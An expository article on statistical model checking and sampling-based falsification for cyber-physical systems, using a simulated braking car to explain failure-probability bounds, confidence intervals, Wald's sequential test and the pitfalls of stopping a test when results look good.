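# Statistical model checking and sampling-based falsification for cyber-physical systems: when each gives a usable safety guarantee

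## The system under test and the questions testing can answer

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls, such as a car with automatic braking, a pacemaker, or an insulin pump that sets its own dose from a glucose sensor. Provoking a failure on a real road or in a real patient could kill someone, so engineers do much of the testing in simulation. They use two main methods. In statistical model checking, they draw simulated runs at random, count the failures, and use the count to bound the probability of failure. In falsification, an algorithm steers the runs towards a failure and returns one if it finds any. A related technique, rare-event estimation, also steers the sampling, but then corrects the estimated probability of failure for the steering. Engineers may offer results from any of these methods as evidence of safety, but each method supports a quite different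 claim.

### Inputs, runs and the braking example

Both methods usually treat the system as a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the term for a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A team with all of its car's source code may therefore still treat the car as a black box, because the code is too complex to reason about. The team picks an input $x$, starts the simulator and looks at the resulting run $f(x)$, a record of speeds, distances and other signals from start to end. The input has to contain everything that varies between runs, including starting conditions, sensor noise, wind and the behaviour of other drivers, which Corso and colleagues call disturbances.

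Some systems take many more input numbers than others. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks of a yearly competition between falsification tools. One benchmark, a ground-collision avoidance system for an F-16, takes three numbers: the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. Another, an automatic transmission, takes a throttle signal and a brake signal. If each signal can jump to a new value every five seconds over a 33-second simulation, the input is fourteen numbers.

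The running example is simpler and has a single input. A car drives towards an obstacle and its sensors misjudge the distance. Let $x$ be the standardised perception error, which is the error in standard deviations from its mean, with positive values when the obstacle seems farther away than it is. In use, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car brakes too late whenever $x$ exceeds 3.72 and brakes in time otherwise, so the failure probability $p$ is about 1 in 10,000. The engineers testing the car don't know the 3.72 threshold or $p$, but the reader does and can check the claims that each method would have led the engineers to make.

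### Writing the requirement down

"Too late" needs an exact meaning before a computer can count late braking. Suppose the requirement is that the car stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle throughout the first 10 seconds of the run. In signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time, that becomes

$$G_{[0,10]}\,(d > 2)$$

where $d$ is the gap in metres and $G$ means "always", here at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds. The notation has few parts. Comparisons such as $d > 2$ combine through "and", "or" and "not", and the timed operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". That is enough for fairly intricate requirements. One of the transmission benchmarks demands that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4.

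Time limits matter because basic statistical model checking needs requirements that a finite run can decide. As Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking*, every simulation has to end in a 1 or a 0. Corso and colleagues give an aircraft requirement that has no time limit: two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. One close encounter violates it, but no finite run can show that it is met. A falsification tool can still use this requirement because it only looks for violations, but counting passes requires an end time. Conversely, no finite run can refute "the car eventually reaches its goal" without a deadline.

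Statistical model checking needs only a pass or fail result from each run, while guided falsification usually also needs the run's robustness. Robustness is a number that measures how far the run stayed from violating the requirement.

### Why engineers rarely prove such systems safe

A proof of safety would give a stronger guarantee than any amount of testing because it would cover every allowed input, but such proofs are hard to obtain, partly for mathematical reasons. Most of these systems are hybrid, meaning they mix continuous motion with sudden switches, like a heater that turns on and off while the room temperature drifts. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* summarises what is known about the basic safety question for hybrid systems, which is whether the system can ever reach a given set of bad states. An algorithm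 can always answer this question for systems whose only continuous variables are clocks, but no general algorithm exists if even one of those clocks can pause.

Proofs are still possible for particular systems, and Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan cite some for adaptive cruise control. The usual method is to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may not be able to reach that state. Nonlinear dynamics and frequent switching tend to make the computed set too large.

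Access is the other obstacle, and probably the harder one to overcome for industrial systems. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators* states in its 2025 extended report that methods that need the system's differential equations in symbolic form do not apply to most large simulators, which exist as models in the engineering tool Simulink or as large custom code bases. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) face an extreme case with ships, where different companies may supply the models of the subsystems and can compile them so that the tester cannot see inside, to protect their intellectual property. Machine learning adds to the difficulty. In 2020 Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions of parameters generally too large for proofs that analyse the weights.

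Engineers also can't test every possibility. If each of the fourteen numbers in the transmission benchmark is limited to ten values, there are $10^{14}$ combinations. Running them all at one per second would take about three million years, and the values in between would still be untested.

### Three questions about failure

The remaining option is to run the simulator a limited number of times and learn what one can. Corso and colleagues divide this work into three tasks, and Sitorus and colleagues still use that division in 2026. In what follows, $\pi(x)$ denotes the probability density of input $x$ in the operating distribution, which is the distribution of conditions the system will encounter in use.

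| Question | Name of the task | In symbols | Answer for the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a failing input exist? | Falsification | find $x$ such that $f(x)$ breaks the requirement | yes, for instance $x = 5$ |
| Which failure is most likely? | Most-likely failure analysis | maximise $\pi(x)$ over the failing inputs | $x$ just above 3.72 |
| How probable is failure? | Failure probability estimation | $p = \Pr[f(x) \text{ breaks the requirement}]$, with $x$ drawn from $\pi$ | about 1 in 10,000 |

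The counterexample $x = 5$ proves that the simulated car can break its requirement. But an error at least that large occurs in only about one in 3.5 million runs, and an engineer with limited time may reasonably want to look at more common failures first. Inputs just above 3.72 are about 265 times as likely as inputs near 5, so the most likely failure is a better guide to what needs fixing.

The likelihood of the most likely failure is a poor guide to the overall risk. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing, with the glide-slope angle and the distance to the runway as the test inputs. The most likely failure they found had a likelihood of 0.02, but they estimated the total failure probability at 0.0058. The likelihood can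 be larger than the total because it is a density, per degree of slope and per nautical mile, and its value would change if distance were measured in kilometres.

Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability accomplishes all three tasks, because the estimation also produces a collection of failures. This is true of their method, which searches for failures, but not of plain random sampling. About nine times in ten, a sample of 1,000 random runs of the braking car contains no failure, which leaves the engineers with some evidence that $p$ is small but no counterexample. Falsification can produce a counterexample, but finding one gives almost no information about $p$, and Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan class a search that finds none as inconclusive.

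### Failure probability and failing volume

Some tools report a quantity that looks like a failure probability and isn't one. The failing volume is the share of the input space that leads to failure, with every input weighted equally:

$$p = \int_{\text{failing } x} \pi(x)\,dx, \qquad V = \frac{\text{volume of the failing inputs}}{\text{volume of all allowed inputs}}.$$

$V$ and $p$ agree if the operating distribution is uniform, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose the engineers test the braking car on perception errors from −6 to 6. The failing part runs from 3.72 to 6, so $V$ is 2.28/12, or 19%, while $p$ is 0.01%. If they widen the range to −10 to 10, $V$ rises to 31% and $p$ doesn't change. The failing volume therefore depends on the test range the engineers choose.

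A bug's failure probability can also be larger than its share of the volume. A different bug that occurred only when the error was within 0.06 of zero would occupy 1% of the range from −6 to 6, but the car would fail in nearly 5% of its runs because errors near zero are more common.

Moss and colleagues found the first kind of gap on a two-input toy problem designed to resemble the runway detector. About 34% of test points failed when they were spread uniformly over the input space. When inputs were drawn from the operating distribution, 252,500 samples were too few to give any estimate of the failure probability. Someone who saw only the uniform test would think the system fails often in operation, though the random runs alone might suggest that it never fails.

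Guided search produces another fraction, the share of its runs that failed. On the runway detector, 571 of the 999 inputs that the algorithm chose, or 57%, led to a missed runway. This fraction mostly reflects how well the algorithm finds failures, and it is neither $p$ nor $V$. Based on the paper's estimate of $p$, 999 ordinary random runs would have produced about 6 failures.

One transmission requirement in the competition is that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. With freely shaped throttle and brake signals, the tool Part-X found a violation in all ten of its trials, after 35 runs on average, and put the failing volume at no more than about 0.0007 with 95% confidence. The figure is plausible, since uniformly random testing found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each. But it doesn't measure how often a real driver would break the limit. The benchmark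 allows throttle values from 0 to 100 and brake values from 0 to 325 but gives no probabilities within those ranges, so holding full throttle for 20 seconds could be very rare or common among real drivers.

For such a model, $p$ is undefined until someone supplies a distribution. Legay and Delahaye give what they call a big warning on the same point, that statistical model checking does not work on models in which some choices are random and others are left open.

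### What a usable guarantee has to state

Suppose the engineers test the braking car with random runs and report the following:

> With 95% confidence, the probability that braking software version 2.3 lets the gap fall to 2 metres or less within 10 seconds is at most 3 in 10,000, when the standardised perception error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The sentence is clumsy but hard to shorten without losing something the reader needs. It bounds the probability that the system fails an exact requirement. If the 3 in 10,000 were instead a bound on the share of the input space that causes failure, the car could still fail every day, because it might encounter those inputs daily.

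The 95% and the 3 in 10,000 measure different things, though people often confuse them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes guarantees of this kind as having two layers of probability. These are how often the system fails, in this case the car, and the chance that a random sample contains fewer failures than the true rate would predict. A 95% confidence level means that if the engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh runs, at least 95% of the resulting statements would be true. It does not mean that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe. A procedure is called sound if it keeps to its stated confidence level whatever the true $p$ is, and some commonly used procedures are not sound.

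Any statement about $p$ should specify the distribution, because $p$ is undefined without one. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate for the runway detector depends largely on the operating model they assumed. Running more simulations cannot establish whether such a model matches real conditions.

Engineers are perhaps most likely to leave out the version. Corso and colleagues hold both the system and its environment fixed in their formulation, so $f$ stays the same from run to run and only the input varies. A software update changes $f$, and so does a change to the simulator. If version 2.4 of the braking software failed at perception errors above 3.5 instead of 3.72, $p$ would more than double, and the old test results would not show it. Sitorus and colleagues swapped in another version of their ship's collision-avoidance system and were able to make their trained search policy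 effective against it as well. That gave them a way to find failures in the new version, but engineers would still have to measure its failure probability.

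## Bounding the failure probability from a fixed number of random runs

Engineers need 9,985 random runs without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the braking car's failure probability is at most 3 in 10,000. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the car works.

### The zero-failure rule

Each run is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability $p$. If the runs are independent and all come from the operating distribution, the chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is above some limit $\varepsilon$, that chance is below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The engineers pick an error chance $\delta$ that they can accept, such as 5%, and make $n$ large enough:

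$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

If all $n$ runs are clean, meaning none fails, and $n \ge \ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, then the failure probability $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For small $\varepsilon$, $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $-\varepsilon$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so 95% confidence takes roughly $3/\varepsilon$ runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for the model checker UPPAAL, gives an example in which 30 clean runs bound the failure probability at 10%.

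Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a failure, or a little over eight hours at one run per second. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of runs by about half, to 46,050, while lowering the bound on the failure probability to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the original number by about ten.

The formula doesn't depend on the system's complexity. Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a simulated two-legged robot whose neural-network controller had layers of 400 neurons, too large for the proof tools of the time. They checked whether it walked a set distance in five seconds without falling or veering off, and needed between 7 and 160 runs on average. So few runs were enough because the target success rates were lenient, at 80%, 88% and 98%.

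The runs must be independent. If a scripting error makes the simulator use every random seed ten times, 29,956 clean runs contain only about 2,996 different ones, and the engineers can claim only that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

A clean sample is also hard to get. The braking car's $p$ is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, so the car meets that limit, but it completes 29,956 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. A car ten times safer does so 74% of the time. For a 95% chance, the failure probability would have to be about 1 in 584,000, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

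### Runs that contain failures

On average, 29,956 runs of the braking car contain three failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, extends the zero-failure argument to such samples. After $m$ failures in $n$ runs, its upper end is the value of $p$ at which $m$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only $\delta/2$. Its lower end is the value at which $m$ or more failures would have a probability of $\delta/2$. In symbols, the interval is

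$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\; m,\; n-m+1\right),\;\; B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\; m+1,\; n-m\right)\right],$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has a share $q$ of its probability. With no failures the lower end is simply 0. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend this interval for estimating probabilities because it is sound for every $p$ and needs relatively few runs.

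Three failures in 29,956 runs give a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. The limit of 1 in 10,000 lies inside this interval, so the engineers can neither confirm nor reject it. If they only want an upper bound, they can put the whole 5% error chance on the upper end, which lowers it to 2.6 in 10,000. With no failures in $n$ runs, the one-sided bound is about $3.0/n$ and the upper end of the two-sided interval is about $3.7/n$.

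Engineers who expect a few failures can allow for them when planning the test. The table gives the number of runs needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence when some failures are allowed. The last column is for a car with a failure probability of 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the limit.

| Failures tolerated | Runs needed | Chance that the better car passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 55% |
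| 1 | about 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 93% |

Every row gives a car with $p$ exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. The additional runs make good cars more likely to pass without making the test easier for bad ones. However, the engineers have to choose the row before they start, because a test whose length depends on the results needs a different calculation. If they plan for zero failures, see one and then extend the test to 47,400 runs, a car at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance rises from 5% to 7.6%.

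### Absolute and relative error

Many tools size their samples with a simpler formula. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the observed failure rate $\hat p$ exceeds $p$ by $h$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2nh^2}$. Allowing an error chance of $\delta/2$ in each direction gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2h^2},$$

where $h$ is the margin of error. The formula also goes by the names Hoeffding and Chernoff-Hoeffding, after later and more general results. It gives the number of runs in advance and holds whatever $p$ turns out to be. It remains in use: *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) sizes its simulations this way.

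Okamoto's bound is simple but requires more runs than necessary. For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate 18,445 runs with Okamoto's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson. For ±0.05, UPPAAL's documentation gives 738 and at most 411, respectively. The Clopper-Pearson figures are for the worst case, when about half the runs fail, and its advantage grows as failures become rarer. Showing that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000 using only runs without failures would take about 150 million runs even with the one-sided form of Okamoto's bound, compared with 29,956 under the zero-failure rule. Budde and colleagues advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities at all.

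More basically, a fixed margin can be much larger than the failure probability being estimated, whichever formula supplies it. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs. About 98% of the time, 18,445 runs of it contain no failure, and the engineers report a failure probability of 0 ± 0.01. The report is correct, but it allows a failure rate as high as one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same runs extends only to 2 in 10,000, so the fixed margin gives an upper bound 50 times looser than the data support.

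*AS2FM* (2025) describes software that converts robot control programs into models for statistical model checking. In its case study, the checker used a 95% confidence level and an error margin of ±0.01, and estimated a 0.499 probability that the robot met its requirement. After a repair the estimate rose to 1, which the paper takes as confirmation that the implementation works as expected. At that margin, the result supports a success probability of at least 0.99, which is also consistent with a robot that fails once in 200 missions.

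For rare failures a relative margin, such as ±10% of $p$, is more informative. The standard deviation of $\hat p$ is about $\sqrt{p/n}$ when $p$ is small, so relative to $p$ it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p/n}}{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, relative precision depends only on how many failures the sample contains. A margin of ±10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 failures, which means 3.8 million runs for the braking car and 384 million for the one-in-a-million system. Establishing an upper limit of 1 in a million takes far fewer runs, about 3 million without a failure, and such a limit is often enough for a safety argument.

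### Tools with unsound defaults

Clopper-Pearson and Okamoto are both sound, but the interval in most introductory textbooks isn't. The Wald interval treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The braking engineers will see no failures in 1,000 runs about nine times in ten. Then $\hat p$ and the square root are both 0, and the formula gives the interval 0 ± 0, which excludes the true $p$. Their nominal 95% interval therefore contains $p$ only about 10% of the time. According to Budde and colleagues, many common methods reach their stated confidence only on average over all values of $p$, while soundness requires it at each value. An average guarantee is of little use to safety engineers, because nearly all their systems have a $p$ close to 0.

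Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. When the user fixed the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for estimating probabilities. Of these, COSMOS and UPPAAL used Clopper-Pearson, and the other three used Okamoto's bound. When the user gave a margin of error and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten tools used a sound method. Most of the others recomputed an interval as runs came in and stopped once it was narrow enough, which can break the guarantee even for Clopper-Pearson.

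The worst failure in the study concerns an expected reward, which is the average of a number measured on each run, such as energy used or damage done. In a small example, about one run in 1,000 takes a path with a very large reward, and that path determines the average. Budde and colleagues repeatedly drew 500 runs and computed the standard 95% interval for the average. It contained the true value only about 39% of the time. This matches $1 - 0.999^{500}$, the chance that 500 runs include the rare path at least once. When the runs miss that path, the data look regular and the interval is narrow but around the wrong value.

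No statistical method can fix this without some limit on how large a reward can be. If the engineers know that rewards lie between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality, the general form of Okamoto's bound, gives a margin of about ±61 from 500 runs. That margin is valid but very wide, since the true average in the example is 1.

On more ordinary models the errors were smaller. The team computed 5,000 intervals for each of 44 expected-reward problems from a standard benchmark collection, using 1,000 runs per interval. The standard interval's coverage was significantly below 95% on ten of the problems, but it averaged 94.6% and was 91% at worst. Stopping once the interval looked narrow enough reduced coverage more, to 72% in the worst case. An unsound default may therefore do little harm when failures are common. It is most misleading when failures are rare, because a small sample will probably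 contain none.

Since the survey, MODES, the checker that Budde and colleagues develop, has adopted Clopper-Pearson as its default, starting with version 3.1.281. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) then extended the tool to bound the whole distribution of a numerical outcome. For the braking car, this could be the smallest gap in each run. With 18,445 runs, the method would bound the share of runs that fall below any given gap to within ±0.01, for all gaps at once. The engineers could find the gap that the car keeps in 95% of runs, give or take a percentage point, but they would learn little about the worst 1 in 10,000, because the margin is again absolute.

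As of August 2026, UPPAAL's documentation still describes the approach that the survey classed as unsound. If the user gives no number of runs, the tool applies Clopper-Pearson sequentially. At the default margin of ±0.05, it can stop after 72 runs if $p$ is small. The braking car would complete those runs without a failure 99% of the time, and the engineers would learn that $p$ is at most 5%. In September 2025, the manual for PRISM, another long-established checker, still listed an interval from Student's t-distribution as the default. Under the manual's formula, a sample without failures again gives an interval of zero width. PRISM users can get a sound interval by selecting the Okamoto method instead.

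New tools still use unproven methods. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (Ghiorzi and Tacchella, 2026) presents a checker for large robotic systems that uses Chen's adaptive sampling method. Budde and colleagues found that this method held up in practice but lacks a full proof. For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula in SCAN's source code (*smc.rs* in scan_core) requires about 18,440 runs if half of them fail, but only 489 if none do. The figure of 489 is reasonable, since by the zero-failure rule 489 runs without a failure put $p$ below 1%.

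A bigger concern is that SCAN currently gives every option the same probability when a model doesn't specify how likely each one is. PRISM does this too, and warns the user. The resulting estimate can be statistically sound but based on probabilities that nobody has measured.

### What 95% confidence means for one system

Suppose the braking software completes 29,956 runs without a failure, and the engineers write that, with 95% confidence, the failure probability $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that the claim is true for this car. In their 2025 paper, Budde and colleagues call it an a priori probability, meaning one that applies before the runs. After the runs, nothing random remains, so the claim is either true or false.

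The chance that a certified car is safe also depends on which cars come in for testing. Suppose a supplier submits 100 versions of the software. Ninety fail 1.1 times in 10,000 runs, just over the limit, and ten fail once in 100,000. Each bad version has a 3.7% chance of passing, so about three of the ninety pass, along with about seven of the ten good ones. The engineers issue 10.7 certificates on average, and nearly a third of them are false. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because only about 3 of the 100 tests led to a false claim. It would also meet its guarantee if all 100 versions were bad, even though every certificate would then be false.

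To turn the result into a probability that this particular car is safe, the engineers would need to know how common bad versions were before the test, which they can't learn from the runs alone.

Testing many versions is routine when a computer designs the controller. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) evolves neural-network controllers for simulated robots. It tests each candidate on random scenarios, adds any failures to the training scenarios and tries again until a candidate passes. It then certifies, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation by the final controller.

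By the zero-failure rule, 459 clean runs are enough for that certificate. If the program stopped there, each bad candidate would have up to a 1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten bad candidates passed could be nearly 10%. The paper's proof doesn't address this accumulated risk because it covers only the last check. Curcio and colleagues report that successful validation took well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios, so the margin in practice was much larger. A candidate that fails 1% of the time would pass 1,000 runs about once in 23,000 attempts, and even 200 bad candidates would have less than a 1% chance of producing a false certificate.

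Curcio and colleagues overstate the result when they write that their humanoid robot never falls, whatever its initial state, because their certificate allows a fall in one scenario out of a hundred.

They also applied the safety part of the check to 25 controllers from a public library, and 19 failed. They conclude that such controllers generally don't satisfy any safety guarantee. But a single violation fails the check, so a controller that falls on average once in 1,000 runs would fail a 1,000-run version 63% of the time, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. Finding out how often the 19 controllers fall would require counting the falls over a fixed number of runs.

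## Testing a failure-rate limit run by run

Engineers often need to know only whether the failure probability $p$ is below a limit. A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough to decide, so it usually takes fewer runs than a test of fixed length. The stopping rule needs careful design, though, and several published methods use an incorrect one.

### Two hypotheses with a gap between them

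In 2002, Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, proposed checking probability limits with a hypothesis test that needs nothing from the system except random runs. For a safety limit, the test decides between two statements:

$$\text{unsafe: } p \ge p_0 \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } p \le p_1, \quad \text{with } p_1 < p_0.$$

The engineers choose two error rates, $\alpha$, the largest acceptable chance of calling an unsafe system safe, and $\beta$, the largest acceptable chance of calling a safe system unsafe. The values between $p_1$ and $p_0$ form the indifference region, where the engineers will accept either verdict.

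The gap is there because no test of reasonable length can separate systems with almost identical failure rates. With a single limit of 1 in 1,000, a car that fails 999 times in a million runs would count as safe and one that fails 1,001 times as unsafe. A test of a few thousand runs passes both about equally often, so it can't pass the first 95% of the time and the second only 5%.

A "safe" verdict rules out $p \ge p_0$, but it doesn't establish that $p \le p_1$, because systems with $p$ between $p_1$ and $p_0$ can pass too. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes a similar point about road tests of automated driving, where a pass limits the chance that a bad system was accepted but doesn't measure how good the system is. The safety requirement therefore belongs at $p_0$. The choice of $p_1$ is mostly practical, since a wider gap between the two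 shortens the test but causes more rejections of systems that are only fairly good.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Younes and Simmons used a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. In 2026, *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) still describes it as the traditional choice in statistical model checkers. The test keeps a running total, the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the results so far. After $n$ runs with $m$ failures, the total is

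$$\Lambda = (n-m)\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \;+\; m\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Every pass raises $\Lambda$ a little and every failure lowers it a lot. The engineers stop and give the verdict "safe" once $\Lambda \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, or "unsafe" once $\Lambda \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Otherwise they run another test.

Suppose they set $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000, $p_1$ at 1 in 10,000 and both error rates at 5%. The thresholds are then +2.944 and −2.944. A pass adds 0.00090 and a failure subtracts 2.303, so:

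- 3,270 clean runs give "safe".
- One failure costs as much evidence as 2,557 clean runs supply, so a car with one failure needs 5,827 passes in all.
- One failure is never enough for "unsafe", but a second one is if it comes within the first 1,844 or so passes.

The zero-failure test for the same limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs, slightly fewer than Wald's test at its quickest. But it rejects the braking car, whose $p$ is 1 in 10,000, about 26% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Wald's test, because a single failure is enough for rejection. A fixed-length test that allows two failures in about 6,300 runs also keeps both error rates below 5%. Wald's test needs about 4,200 runs on average for the braking car, but it has no fixed maximum and can take much longer.

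Younes and Simmons's paper and Legay and Delahaye's overview both print the test's two verdicts the wrong way round, so anyone who programs the test from the literature should check which threshold leads to which verdict.

The threshold formulas are also slightly approximate, because $\Lambda$ can jump past a threshold. Wald showed that the two actual error rates add up to no more than $\alpha + \beta$, but one of them may exceed its target, though often neither does. In an example that Legay and Delahaye cite, with targets of 20% and 10%, simulation gave error rates of 17.5% and 8.2%. When failures are rare, the safety-critical error rate has less margin below its target, because each clean run moves $\Lambda$ so little that it lands almost exactly on the upper threshold. A car with $p$ at 1 in 1,000 passes 5.1% of the time. Raising the upper threshold to $\ln 20$, which takes 3,327 clean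 runs, brings that rate below 5%.

### Inside the indifference region

When a system's failure probability is between the two limits, the verdict depends heavily on chance. The table shows how the 1-in-1,000 test turns out for cars with different failure probabilities.

| True $p$ | Chance of "safe" | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3,350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.6% | 4,200 |
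| 3 in 10,000 | 73% | 5,400 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 38% | 4,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 2,500 |

The test takes longest in the middle rows, where the result matters least. Only the "safe" verdicts in the last row are false in the sense that matters for the safety claim. This assumes that the indifference region counts as the permitted margin of error, and Budde and colleagues accept the test as sound on the same condition.

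If the indifference region is placed around the safety limit, as is common in textbooks, a "safe" result does not reliably mean that $p$ is below that limit. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulation in which the true probability was only 0.001 away from a limit of 0.5. With a wide indifference region, Wald's test was right about half the time. The paper also mentions a variant that runs two of Wald's tests side by side and can end as "undecided", from which engineers can at least learn that the system is near the limit.

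### Stopping when the interval looks good

If engineers instead compute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, they tend to underestimate the failure rate when failures are rare. The interval's width depends on the same data as the estimate, so a sample that happens to contain too few failures gives a narrower interval and is more likely to end the testing.

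The same thing happens when engineers test a limit by recomputing the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound after every run and stopping when it drops to 1 in 1,000. A car whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then gets several chances to pass, as it does when engineers extend a planned test after a failure. The first chance comes at run 2,995, when the car has a 5% chance of passing. By the time the engineers have allowed three failures, at about 7,750 runs, its total chance of passing has risen to 10.8%.

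If they never give up, the chance is 100%. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random sums stray from their average. The observed failure rate will eventually deviate from the true rate by more than any fixed number of standard deviations, in both directions. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same law to show that a procedure can compute a valid interval at each step and still be certain to stop on a wrong one.

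They found this mistake in six earlier papers on Markov decision processes, which are models where a controller picks actions and chance determines what follows. The mistake invalidates those papers' proofs, though not necessarily their numerical results. Robot experiments show that it also matters in practice. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compared ways of deciding which of two robot controllers succeeds more often. A standard test designed for a fixed number of trials exceeded its stated error rate when it was applied repeatedly as trials came in, while three tests designed for repeated checking stayed within theirs.

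Kueffner and colleagues replace the ordinary intervals with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value at once. The engineers can then stop sampling whenever they like. Each interval has to be wider than an ordinary one at the same sample size, but their tool still needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool because it made better use of the data.

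### Tests without an indifference region

Some tests are designed to give a correct verdict, at a chosen confidence level, for every $p$ except the limit itself. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed one for requirements that compare several runs, such as how much an engine's behaviour changes when its parameters vary slightly. After each batch of runs, the test computes the Clopper-Pearson error chance for the verdict the data support, and stops when that chance is low enough. They used it to check a Toyota powertrain model at 99% confidence with a few hundred samples.

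The guarantee doesn't hold for values of $p$ close to the limit. The proof assumes that the Clopper-Pearson error bound applies at whatever run the test stops, but the bound only covers a stopping point that the engineers fix beforehand. If a car's failure rate is exactly at the limit, the test is certain to stop eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm, so the chances of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 100%. These chances are almost the same for cars just above and just below the limit. "Safe" is wrong for the car above the limit and "unsafe" is wrong for the car below it, so at least one of them gets a wrong verdict about half the time or more.

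A test that keeps both error rates at 5% on either side of the limit must run forever at least 90% of the time on a system exactly at the limit. Reijsbergen and colleagues describe two such tests, the Azuma test and the Darling-Robbins test. Both stop only when the count of failures leaves bounds that widen just fast enough to maintain those error rates as runs accumulate. With a limit of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.6, the Azuma test took 380 runs on average and Darling-Robbins about 1,170, and both were right in all 1,000 trials. Wald's test took 37 runs and was right 95% of the time.

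These two tests are impractical for rare failures. Reijsbergen and colleagues calculate that the Azuma test needs about 3.9 million runs when $p$ is 0.001 away from the limit, even if the engineers guess that distance correctly in advance. The braking car's failure rate is 0.0009 away from a limit of 1 in 1,000, and Wald's test reaches a decision in about 4,200 runs. The Azuma and Darling-Robbins tests need more runs because their bounds don't take into account how little the count of a rare event varies.

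For safety work, it is probably better to drop the "unsafe" verdict from Wald's test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this leaves an anytime-valid test, whose error rate holds however often the engineers look at the data and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such tests through a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the car is unsafe. With the limits above, every pass multiplies the money by 1.0009 and every failure divides it by ten. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000 or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

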